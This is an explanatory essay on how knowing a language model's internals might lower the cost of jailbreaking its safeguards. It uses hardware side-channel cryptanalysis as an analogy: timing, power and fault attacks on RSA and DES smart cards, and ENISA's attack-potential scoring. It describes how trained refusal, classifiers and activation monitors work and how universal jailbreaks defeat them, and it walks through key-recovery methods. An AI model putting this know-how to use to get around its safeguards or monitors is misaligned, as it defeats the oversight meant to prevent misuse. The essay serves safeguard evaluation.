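# How knowledge of model internals lowers the cost of defeating safeguards

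## What do safeguards protect, and what counts as knowing a model's internals?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that offer these models to the public add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside a model represent and do in order to explain its behaviour. They also explain how safeguards work, often in public.

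Makers of cryptographic hardware, such as the chips in bank cards, faced a similar situation earlier. From the 1990s on, researchers recovered secrets from these chips by timing them, measuring their power use and disturbing them during computations. The industry learned to measure how much easier it is to attack a chip when the attacker knows its design. There is no settled measure of this kind for language models, and even defining one takes some groundwork.

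### From text to activations to output

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, commonly dozens. Each layer mixes into a token's list some information from the tokens before it, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". It also transforms each list on its own. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and the numbers the layers multiply by are called weights. Developers set the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and they differ for every text. The model's internals are its weights and activations.

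The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is *e* to the power *z*ᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

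A model's weights and activations are numbers without labels. An activation of 0.73 in the fortieth layer might reflect the language of the text, its subject, or, more likely, a small share of many things at once. Someone who has the complete weights has all the numbers but not their meanings, which interpretability researchers try to work out.

### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard usually blocks access to an ability that the model already has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on government tests of more than 30 advanced systems, found that successful jailbreaks extract forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so the knowledge was already in the weights. Developers can also try to keep harmful knowledge out of the model, mainly by filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry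 body, calls this approach capability limitation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). There is early evidence that filtering works, but it remains unclear how precisely it can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge.

Trained refusal is the most familiar safeguard. Developers train the model further on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, which adjusts its weights until a refusal becomes more likely than a helpful answer. The refusal behavior is spread through the same weights that produce the model's other answers, rather than written into the program as a rule, and its reliability varies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

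A classifier is a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. Its designers have to choose how readily it blocks them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes setting a "safety margin" for cybersecurity requests, which means its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin lets less harm through but blocks more requests from honest users.

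Some monitors screen activations instead of text. In the simplest design, the monitor multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This takes little extra compute because the model already computes its activations. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defences against cyber misuse with GPT-5.6. Such a monitor relies on a link between a certain pattern of activations and a certain kind of request, which is the kind of link that interpretability research studies.

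Account-level measures concern the person asking. Companies ban users they catch misusing a model, review conversations afterwards, and vary the rules by customer. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as high risk. Anthropic (2026) released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and limited the more permissive one to vetted users. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by GovAI, therefore recommends that companies report on safeguards for each major form in which they offer a model, rather than once per model. The paper gives the views of its researchers, not of GovAI.

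An explanation of a model's internals may reveal a good deal about trained refusal and activation monitors, which depend directly on those internals. It is less relevant to a text classifier, which is a different network with its own internals, and to an account ban, which has no internals to explain.

### Access, understanding and instructions

Access is what an attacker can see of a model and do with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three grades of access for outside testers. Black-box access means sending queries and seeing outputs, which is all that an ordinary customer can do. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include some activations or the probabilities behind each token. The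 boundaries are slightly blurred, because analysts can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities alone. Everybody has white-box access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

Having a model's weights, knowing how the model works, and being able to break it are three different things, though they are easy to confuse. An office safe with a combination dial illustrates the difference. A night cleaner who finds the safe open with its back panel off has access to every wheel and lever, but doesn't know what any of them does. The engineer who designed the safe understands it completely, but he has retired abroad and can't get to it. A third person has bought a list of the moves that open this make of safe. He has never seen the inside and doesn't know why the moves work, but he can open the safe if he can reach the dial.

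A person can have access to a language model's internals, an understanding of them, or instructions for defeating its safeguards, without having all three. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has access to billions of numbers, but no explanation of what they do. Someone who reads a paper on how refusal works in one company's model has some understanding, but no access to another company's model (unless an accessible model is similar enough to serve as a stand-in). Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum has instructions and needs neither access nor understanding, at least until the developer blocks that jailbreak.

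Access, understanding and instructions can each help to produce the others. Access makes understanding easier to gain, and understanding may shorten the search for instructions. But an automated search through a model with open internals can also find instructions that nobody understands, including the person running the search. This makes it harder to blame interpretability for a given attack, because the attacker might have succeeded with access alone.

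Existing schemes draw part of this distinction. Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model separately from information about it, such as its training data, test results and safety measures. In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort the technique then takes to use. Neither scheme has a separate category for understanding what the internals do.

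### Why cost is the measure

Attacker cost is the sum of the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that a successful attack takes. For the safe, that might be three hours at the dial, a trained ear, the maker's drawings, a night alone in the building and a stethoscope. Hours and drawings have no common unit, so the sum is imprecise until somebody assigns values to the parts, as hardware evaluators do with a points system. The parts also affect one another. The drawings may cut three hours to twenty minutes, or they may make no difference because the guard at the front door was what kept the burglar out. Making knowledge easier to get helps only those attackers who were held back by a lack of knowledge, or of something that knowledge can replace.

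The effort needed to defeat a safeguard can sometimes be calculated. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. A person who tries one every ten seconds needs up to 53 days to go through them, and a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second. Calling such a password "breakable" therefore conveys very little unless we also say who is trying to break it and with what tools.

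No such formula exists for a language model's safeguards. An attacker looks for a flaw rather than working through a list of known length, and nobody can say beforehand how long that will take, so evaluators have to find out by trying. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested. A test of whether safeguards can ever fail would therefore not distinguish between these systems, although expert attackers needed ten minutes for one and over seven hours for another. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues base their whole argument on this kind of effort. A hypothetical developer estimates the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate in a quantitative model of how much the safeguards deter misuse.

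Safeguards are useful even if they only delay misuse. An ability that only the most advanced models have today will be cheap to reproduce in a few years. Safeguards on those models can postpone the day when anybody can misuse it, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. Attackers also weigh the effort a jailbreak takes against their alternatives. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak gains an attacker nothing now, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

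An estimate of the hours needed to defeat a safeguard should separate the time it takes to find an attack from the time it takes to repeat it. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs raised the same issue about military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Some authorities held that a cipher was good enough if the enemy needed three or four hours to break it, since orders in the field go stale by then. Kerckhoffs disagreed because many messages matter for longer than a day, and because an enemy who has broken one message can read every other message under the same key without repeating the work. The same applies to jailbreaks, as far as others can reuse them.

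### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs is better known for another demand in the same study, which makes sense only if you know what a key is. A cipher consists of a method and a key. If the method is to move every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, the key is that number. With key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN, and a recipient who knows the key moves the letters back. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines encipherment as scrambling data according to a secret key. The alphabet cipher is weak because an enemy who knows the method has only 25 keys to try. A modern cipher may have 2¹²⁸ keys. An enemy who knows its entire method would still need around ten billion billion years to try them all at a trillion guesses per second.

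Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He wrote that the system must not require secrecy, by which he meant hiding the cipher's physical apparatus, the tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army that relies on hiding these has to give them to many people and may lose one in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could freely copy. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. For example, a general who loses a key can pick another, but losing the code dictionary means the whole army needs a new one.

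The principle is about what designers should assume, and it doesn't require them to publish anything. A hidden design can still add to an attacker's work, because the attacker has to spend time figuring it out. But a leak or a good research paper can suddenly remove that extra work, and the designer has no quick way to restore it.

A safeguard that met Kerckhoffs's standard would be just as secure after researchers explained how it works. It is far from clear that trained refusal meets this standard, or what its secret key would be. An open-weight model has nothing left to serve as a key, because all its parameters are public. If refusal works partly because attackers don't understand it, each good explanation weakens that protection. Which part of an attacker's work does such an explanation reduce, and by how much?

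## How did timing, power and fault attacks get past sound ciphers?

Cryptographers have traditionally judged a cipher as a piece of mathematics. They assume, as Kerckhoffs advised, that an attacker knows the whole method, and that he also has some intercepted messages and reasonable computing power. If nobody can find the key under these conditions, they consider the cipher sound. But a cipher runs on a machine, which takes time, draws current and sometimes produces errors.

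Spies exploited side channels long before academics wrote about them. *Techniques of Side Channel Cryptanalysis* (Muir, 2001) recounts that in 1956 the British security service MI5 lacked the computing power to break the cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. Peter Wright, a government scientist, suggested using a microphone. MI5 placed one near the machine during a visit to repair a telephone, and listened to the rotors click as clerks reset them each morning. The clicks revealed the positions of two or three rotors, which left few enough settings for MI5's computers to try. The British read the embassy's messages for several years.

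The clicks were a side channel, an unintended signal that depends on secret data. They revealed part of the key, which made the search for the rest feasible. Between 1995 and 1999, researchers published timing, power and fault attacks on modern chips. These attacks differ a good deal in how much the attacker has to know about the chip beforehand.

### Timing attacks

The American cryptographer Paul Kocher (1995) warned in *Announce*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that anyone who measures how long a system takes to process messages may be able to find its secret key. He set out this timing attack the following year in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*.

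RSA, which people use to sign digital messages, was one of the systems at risk. The owner of an RSA key picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* and another number, *e*. She also uses *p* and *q* to compute a secret number, *d*. To sign a message *M*, written as a number, she computes *S* = *M*ᵈ mod *N*, the remainder when *M*ᵈ is divided by *N*. Anyone can check the signature *S* by confirming that *S*ᵉ mod *N* equals *M*. Finding *d* from the public numbers seems to require splitting *N* into *p* and *q*, and the owner chooses an *N* too large for that to be practical.

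The secret *d* has hundreds of digits, so no computer could multiply *M* by itself *d* times. Programmers use a shortcut called square-and-multiply. The program reads *d* in binary from left to right, starting with the number 1. At every bit it squares the number it has, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by *M*. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are:

| Bit of the exponent | Squaring gives | Extra multiplication | Result so far |
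|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | by *M* | *M* |
| 1 | *M*² | by *M* | *M*³ |
| 0 | *M*⁶ | none | *M*⁶ |
| 1 | *M*¹² | by *M* | *M*¹³ |

Each 1 in the exponent takes two operations and each 0 takes one. The exponent 1101 takes seven operations and 1001 takes six, so an attacker can tell them apart by timing the computation. The 1101 can't be told from 1011 or 1110 this way, because they also take seven. On this reasoning, the total time reveals how many ones the exponent contains but not their positions, which would be a small leak.

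Kocher found the positions as well, because a multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. In his extreme example, multiplication is normally very fast but, for a few pairs of numbers, takes longer than an entire signature normally does. An attacker who knows the message and has worked out the first bits of *d* can calculate which numbers the program would multiply next if the next bit were 1. He looks at the messages for which that multiplication would be slow. If the program signs any of them quickly, it can't have done the multiplication, so the bit is 0. If it signs all of them slowly, the bit is probably 1.

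Real differences are much smaller, so the attacker needs many timings and some statistics. For each message, he calculates how long the next step would take if his guess were right and subtracts that from the total time. He then calculates the variance of the results, which measures how widely they scatter. If a signature consists of ten steps that each contribute one unit of variance, subtracting a correctly predicted step leaves nine units. Subtracting the time of a step that never happened introduces an unrelated number, which raises the variance to eleven. The attacker keeps the guess that gives the smaller variance and moves on to the next bit, using the same timings.

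Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium computer with RSAREF, a freely available cryptographic library that handles two bits of the exponent at a time. A single multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12, and a whole exponentiation took about 0.42 seconds. With 250 timings, the correct guess for a pair of bits had a smaller variance than a wrong guess in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons. The attacker can correct mistakes, because a wrong guess spoils every prediction after it and the variance stops falling. The attacker then goes back and tries the other candidates. Without this correction, the chance of getting all 127 pairs in a key right would be about one in five million.

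This attack requires knowledge of the design, because each prediction is a simulation of the target's program. Kocher assumed that the attacker knew the design, though he thought the attacker could probably infer it from the timings. In Muir's version, the attacker buys the same model of computer and measures the steps on it. Muir's results were weaker than the theory predicted. Against a toy 64-bit exponent, he identified 60% of the two-bit pieces he tested with 100 timings and 78% with 1,000. He also points out that this form of the attack fails against RSAREF's actual signing routine. Like many RSA programs, RSAREF signs with a faster method that hides the intermediate numbers from someone who only observes. The fault attack exploited this faster method.

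### Simple power analysis

A chip's transistors draw current when they switch on or off. To record this current, an attacker puts a small resistor in the chip's supply line and measures the voltage across it many thousands of times per operation. The recording of one run is called a trace. Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, announced in 1998 that it could extract keys from traces. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun gave a full account in *Differential Power Analysis* in 1999, noting that suitable recording equipment for an ordinary computer cost less than $400.

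In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the secret off a power trace. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) includes a trace from a device that computes with an RSA key by square-and-multiply. Each squaring appears as a low bump and each multiplication as a taller one. A low bump followed by a tall one means 1, and a low bump alone means 0, so the exponent 1101 would appear as low, tall, low, tall, low, low, tall. Kocher's timing attack needed hundreds of timings and a simulation to recover the positions of the ones, which are visible here in a single trace.

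A trace can also reveal how a chip works. Muir recorded a trace from a smart card, a plastic card with a chip in it, while it encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES was the American government's cipher from 1977, and banks still relied on it heavily in the 1990s. It scrambles each message in 16 rounds, and the trace showed a pattern repeated 16 times. Each repetition began with a dip shaped like a V or a W, and the sequence of shapes matched the published schedule by which DES shifts its key by one place in some rounds and two in others. From this Muir worked out that the card generated each round's key as it went along, a design detail he could otherwise have learned only from the maker.

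Simple power analysis works only if the differences in power use are large enough to see and the attacker can recognise what they mean. Muir observes that recognising them is easier with details of the program, ideally its source code. Engineers can usually prevent the attack fairly easily by removing steps that depend on a secret bit.

### Differential power analysis

Differential power analysis finds differences that are far too small to see. It uses statistics on many traces, and the classic example is DES.

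A DES key has 56 bits. In every round, the chip takes 48 of them, combines them with half of the data, and cuts the result into eight pieces of six bits. Each piece goes into its own lookup table, called an S-box, which returns four bits. So every bit that leaves an S-box depends on only six bits of the key. Because the tables are public, anyone who has an encrypted message and guesses six key bits can work backwards through the last round to calculate a particular bit that the chip held just before it, though the result is reliable only if the guess is correct.

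The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker records, say, 1,000 encryptions under the same key, with 100,000 measurements in each trace, and keeps the encrypted messages.
2. He picks an S-box and guesses the six key bits that enter it.
3. For every message, he uses the guess to calculate one bit inside the chip, and puts the trace on one of two piles according to whether the bit comes out as 1 or 0.
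4. At each moment, he averages the measurements in each pile and subtracts one average from the other.
5. He repeats this for all 64 possible guesses and picks the one with the largest spike.

A wrong guess gives the correct bit only about half the time, so it sorts the traces into two piles almost at random, and the difference between the piles' averages shrinks towards zero as the number of traces grows. The right guess puts all the traces in which the chip handled a 1 in one pile and all those with a 0 in the other. If a 1 draws even slightly more or less current than a 0, the difference between the averages spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit.

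Figures from Kocher and colleagues show why averaging is so effective. They recorded 4,000 encryptions on a smart card running AES, the cipher that replaced DES. At one chosen moment, the average reading was 116.9 units when a certain bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Single readings scattered around these averages with a standard deviation of about 10, so one reading is weak evidence of the bit's value. By Muir's formula, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about 2σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading and *n* is the number of traces. With 100 traces the error is 2 units. With 4,000 it is about 0.3, so the 5-unit gap is about sixteen times the error.

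At 100 traces the gap is 2.5 times the error, which is decent evidence if the attacker knows which moment to look at. If he has to search 100,000 moments, chance alone produces more than a thousand gaps of that size. He can still find the real one, but he needs more traces to do it.

An attacker who guessed the whole DES key at once would face 2⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion. The spike lets him confirm six bits without knowing any of the others, as if a thief could test each wheel of a combination lock separately. Each of the eight S-boxes takes 64 guesses, so he needs 512 guesses to find 48 bits. The last round doesn't use the remaining eight bits, so he tries all 256 combinations and checks which one decrypts a message properly, bringing the total to 768 guesses. Each of the 512 guesses requires averaging 1,000 traces of 100,000 points. Together they take about 51 billion additions,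 or roughly a minute's work for an ordinary computer today. He can use the same traces for all eight S-boxes.

The attacker has to know which cipher the chip runs and see either the messages going in or those coming out. He also needs his equipment on the supply line while the chip repeatedly uses the same key. But he doesn't need to know the chip's wiring or code, or when it handles the bit in question, because he computes the difference at every moment and finds the right one by its spike. Kocher and colleagues concluded in 1999 that the attack requires "little or no information about the target implementation" and that software can automate it. They had also used it to work out unknown ciphers, by guessing what a device computes and checking for spikes.

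The attack also worked on a wide range of devices. In *Differential Power Analysis*, the 1998 announcement that shares its title with the later paper, Kocher reported that his company, Cryptography Research, had tried the attacks on a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable. A year later the count was almost 50 products of various kinds. The company had a commercial interest in this news, since it had applied for patents on defences, but others soon obtained the same results. Muir found DES key bits with 1,000 traces while working in the laboratory of Pitney Bowes, a maker of postage meters, and by 2011 researchers had carried out such attacks on hundreds of devices. The card makers used different designs and kept the details secret, but that secrecy had not protected any of the cards Kocher's company tested.

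### Fault attacks

Timing and power attacks measure a chip without disturbing its operation. In September 1996, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton announced that a chip's errors can reveal just as much. Their 1997 paper, *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*, showed that a single incorrect signature is enough to break a common form of RSA.

The vulnerable form is the faster signing method mentioned above. The device calculates the signature's remainders after division by *p* and by *q*, then combines them. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one number below *N* fits both remainders. This takes about a quarter as long as calculating with *N* directly, because multiplying smaller numbers is quicker.

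An example with small numbers shows what goes wrong. Let *p* = 11 and *q* = 13, so *N* = 143, with public exponent *e* = 7 and a matching secret exponent of 103. To sign the message 5, the device calculates that the signature leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 13. The only number below 143 with both remainders is 125, so that is the signature. Anyone can confirm it, because 125⁷ leaves a remainder of 5, the original message, when divided by 143.

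Now suppose that something disturbs the second calculation and the device gets 9 instead of 8. The number that leaves 4 when divided by 11 and 9 when divided by 13 is 48, so the device puts out 48. The attacker asks for the same signature again and this time gets the correct 125. Both numbers leave 4 when divided by 11, so their difference must be a multiple of 11:

125 − 48 = 77 = 7 × 11

The attacker, who doesn't yet know that 11 is one of the primes, calculates the greatest common divisor of 77 and the public number 143 and gets 11. He then divides 143 by 11 to get 13, the other prime, and can compute the secret exponent as easily as the owner did. Finding a greatest common divisor is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits, although factoring such numbers directly is not.

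The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra noticed that an attacker can factor the modulus without the correct signature, by raising the faulty one to the public power *e* and comparing the result with the message. In the example, 48⁷ leaves a remainder of 126 when divided by 143. Subtracting the message, 5, gives 121, and the greatest common divisor of 121 and 143 is again 11.

The errors can be of any kind and number, as long as they affect only one of the two calculations. The attacker therefore needs to know almost nothing about the chip except that it takes this shortcut. RSA programs that don't take it are much harder to attack. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, estimate that attacking them requires about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit *N*, and the errors have to be of a particular kind.

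Boneh and his colleagues described their attacks as theoretical and expected that the sensors in most smart cards would make it more expensive to cause useful errors than the result was worth. But people who broke pay-television cards already had a cheap way to cause such errors. In *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, Anderson and Kuhn (1997) describe how these hackers disturbed the clock signal that sets a chip's pace, for example by inserting a few pulses at four times the normal speed. Some signals inside the chip then arrive too late, so the processor carries out a wrong instruction. Against RSA, the glitch hardly needs to be timed, because a card spends most of its signing time on the two calculations and almost any glitch that changes the output will do.

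Fault attacks also work on DES, which has no primes to factor. Biham and Shamir (1997), in *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems*, compared correct and faulty encryptions of the same message. If an error flips one bit shortly before the end of the encryption, the attacker can work out how an S-box's input and output changed. Only some keys are compatible with both changes. In an example from Muir, just two of the 64 possible values for six key bits remain. Biham and Shamir simulated errors at random points in the encryption and needed between 50 and 200 pairs of encryptions, because errors in the early rounds gave no useful information.

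Anderson and Kuhn replaced random errors in the data with glitches aimed at individual instructions. If the attacker can make the chip skip the step that mixes in a certain part of the key, or stop after one or two rounds instead of 16, one to ten faulty encryptions are enough to recover the key. To aim the glitch, the attacker has to know when each instruction runs. Anderson and Kuhn pointed out that he could often buy this knowledge, because card manufacturers sold development kits for a few thousand dollars, with complete documentation and real cards to practise on.

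Part of the drop from 50–200 encryptions to ten or fewer comes from the kind of error used, not from the manual, since skipping an instruction reveals more than flipping a random bit. Anderson and Kuhn thought an attacker without documentation could still find the right moment by trial and error, since he has to experiment with each card anyway and there aren't many moments to try. Even a secret cipher offered limited protection. They report Biham and Shamir's estimate that about 500 faulty encryptions would expose the general structure of an unknown cipher similar to DES, and about 10,000 would expose the contents of its S-boxes.

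### Learning from a copy of the device

Someone who practises on a purchased card can learn both when its instructions run and how it leaks information. An attack that begins with this kind of study is called a profiled attack. The best-known is the template attack, which Chari, Rao and Rohatgi described in 2002.

Without a profile, the attacker has to assume how the current depends on the data. A common assumption is that it rises with the number of ones in the data. This is only roughly true, and it may be quite wrong for a particular chip. Kocher and colleagues describe a test board that draws noticeably less power when it stores a byte of zeros, and less still when the new byte is the same as the old one. This pattern would be hard to guess from a general theory of chips. An attacker who tests for the wrong pattern and finds nothing can't tell whether the chip leaks nothing or his assumption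 is wrong.

In a template attack, the attacker gets a copy of the target whose key he knows or can set. He records a few hundred to a few thousand traces and builds a template for each value the secret data can take, consisting of the average reading and the spread. He then records the real target and calculates how likely its readings would be under the templates for each possible value of a piece of the key.

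Suppose, with numbers close to those of the AES card above, that the copy's readings averaged about 117 when a certain bit was 1 and about 122 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The target now gives a reading of 112, which is half a standard deviation below the first average and one below the second. If the readings follow a bell curve, 112 is about 1.45 times as likely if the bit is 1. One such reading is weak evidence, but the ratios from successive readings multiply. If a key guess predicts the bit for every encryption, and ten readings each favour its predictions over a rival's by the same factor, the odds are more than 40 to 1.

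Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, carried out both kinds of attack on the same DES device, which makes his numbers more informative than most. The other published counts for DES differ in more than the attacker's knowledge:

| Source of the counts | With less preparation | With more preparation | Do the counts refer to the same target and kind of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standaert | about 100 encryptions | about 50, after hundreds to thousands on a copy | Yes |
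| Kocher and colleagues | 1,000 in a worked example | fewer than 15 with "automated template DPA" | No, the cards may differ |
| Biham and Shamir, then Anderson and Kuhn | 50 to 200 pairs with random errors | 1 to 10 faulty encryptions with aimed glitches | No, the errors differ |

In the one fair comparison, a profile halved the number of encryptions needed. This was a textbook demonstration on a single unprotected device, so the factor of two may not be typical. The reduction of more than 98% in the second row is exaggerated by its generous starting point of 1,000 traces. Kocher had remarked in 1998 that the spikes would be visible with far fewer. The 1999 paper also doesn't report how much preparation the faster method took.

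Standaert's profile can be useful even if the attacker has to record more encryptions in total. If he records 1,000 traces on the copy in order to need 50 fewer on each target, he has to attack 20 targets to make up the difference. But as Muir notes, he can reuse a profile on other devices of the same type, even though each has its own key. Encryptions on the target are also harder to get than encryptions on the copy. He can leave his own card running for a month, but he may have a stolen card for only an afternoon, or the real card may change its key after a fixed number of uses. If he can record only 60 encryptions from Standaert's device, he succeeds with the profile and probably fails without it.

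Differential power analysis broke smart cards whose design the attackers didn't know, so keeping a design secret was a poor substitute for preventing the leak through power consumption. Knowing the design still reduced the number of measurements or faults an attacker needed, which mattered most when access to the target was limited. Measuring the value of an explanation therefore requires comparing the effort needed to attack the same target with access alone and with both access and understanding. If access alone already makes the attack as easy as it was against the smart cards of 1998, understanding the target saves little effort.

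## How do hardware evaluators price knowledge of a design?

Makers of chips for bank cards and passports usually have an independent laboratory attack a new chip before they sell it. The laboratory can work from the chip alone, as most thieves would have to, or from the chip and its design documents. It will probably find more flaws with the documents, but a flaw that it found in a week might have taken an outsider a year. European evaluators correct for this difference with a system that assigns points for knowledge of the design.

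### Testing with and without the documents

Kocher (2005), in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, compared the two kinds of test. In a black-box test, the laboratory gets no design information. Its staff record power traces, guess how the chip works and which protections it has, test their guesses, and report whether they extracted a key. This test suits makers, who keep their trade secrets and pay relatively little. It is also a useful filter, since most of the products Kocher's company tested for vulnerability to power analysis failed at this stage.

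A pass is weaker evidence, since inexperienced laboratories miss flaws. Kocher wrote that some makers had chosen weaker laboratories because they charged less and passed more products. He also warned that many protections that might survive "cookbook" black-box tests fail against someone who knows their design. Suppose a chip pauses at random moments so that its traces don't line up. A tester who averages the traces as usual sees no spike and passes the chip. An attacker who knows what the pauses look like can cut them out, line up the rest and find the spike.

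In a clear-box test, the evaluator has full design information and checks the maker's reasons for thinking that the chip resists attack. Kocher found this generally easier to do well than a black-box test. The evaluator needs to understand only the chip's own protections, not every protection a maker might have used, and can skip experiments that the documents show to be pointless. Knowing the design therefore replaces some of the skill and measurements that a black-box test requires. But if the documents are incomplete, or if the maker added protections without a testable argument for why they work, the laboratory can offer little more than an informed opinion.

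Kocher concluded that nobody can get much assurance without clear-box testing. His company sold testing equipment and licensed protections, so it stood to gain from stricter tests, but the pausing chip shows why his conclusion still holds.

### Two phases and six factors

After clear-box testing, evaluators still have to estimate how hard the same attack would have been for someone without the design documents. In Europe, they do this using *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA issued the second version in February 2025, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it part of the EU's certification scheme. That version applies to certifications begun since 29 December 2025, while those already under way by then can keep using the earlier one.

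Evaluators split an attack into identification, which is creating the attack and showing that it works on the product, and exploitation, which is repeating it on another copy. They assume that a different person does the exploitation, following a step-by-step script from the first. ENISA acknowledges that this is the worst case, because rival criminal gangs may not share their scripts. The card method derives from a general method for security evaluations that doesn't have this split. ENISA added it because card issuers need to know what happens once someone publishes a script online.

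In each phase, evaluators score up to six factors:

| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour 0, under a day 1, under a week 2, under a month 3, over a month 5, over four months 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, experts in several fields 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6, critical+ 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, impractical |
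| Number of devices needed | under 10: 0, under 30: 1, under 100: 2, over 100: 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | none 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, several bespoke kinds 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Open samples | public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 | not available |

Evaluators assign equipment levels mainly by price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more than that. Open samples, discussed below, are special test devices.

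The evaluators add up the points for the least demanding attack they can find. A total of 31 or more means the chip resists attackers with high attack potential. A total of 25 to 30 means it resists those with moderate potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, and 16 to 20 basic. A chip that can be defeated by an attack worth 15 points or fewer gets no rating. The upper bands matter commercially. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for the secure chips in identity and payment cards, covers protection at the moderate and high levels.

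Evaluators grade knowledge of a design by how closely the maker guards the information. Anyone can easily get public information, for example from the internet. The maker shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Only particular teams at the maker have sensitive information. Critical information stays with teams that strictly need it, on computers and premises with strong protection against intruders. Only a few individuals have access to critical+ information, and it may be unreadable without the maker's own software, so stealing it would take so long that somebody would probably notice.

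The score for knowledge of a design measures how hard the information is to get, not how much it helps the attacker. A closely guarded document adds nothing to the total if the attack doesn't require it. If an attack requires several documents, only the most closely guarded one counts.

Exploitation rarely requires knowledge of the design, because the first attacker's script already contains what the second attacker needs. For example, a fault attack may work only if a pulse hits one spot on the chip at one moment. The first attacker may have had to reverse-engineer the hardware or the program to find that spot and moment, but the second only needs to aim and time the pulse as the script specifies. ENISA says it would be unusual for exploitation to require sensitive or critical information. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every device shares, exploitation generally scores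 no points, because the script can include the key.

### A worked score

Suppose an attacker wants the secret key in a bank card. The chip has a protection that only a small team at the maker understands. With that team's documents, an expert can find a working attack in under a month, using a high-end oscilloscope and a handful of cards. Someone with moderate skill and similar equipment can then repeat the attack on another card in less than a day.

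The first column below scores this attack. The second scores it for a case where the maker has published the design. In the third, somebody has also published a detailed procedure for attacking this family of chips, so a proficient person can find the version that works on this card in less than a day.

| | Secret design | Public design | Public design and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 3 | 3 | 1 |
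| Identification: expertise | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: knowledge | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **26** | **20** | **15** |
| **Band** | moderate | basic | no rating |

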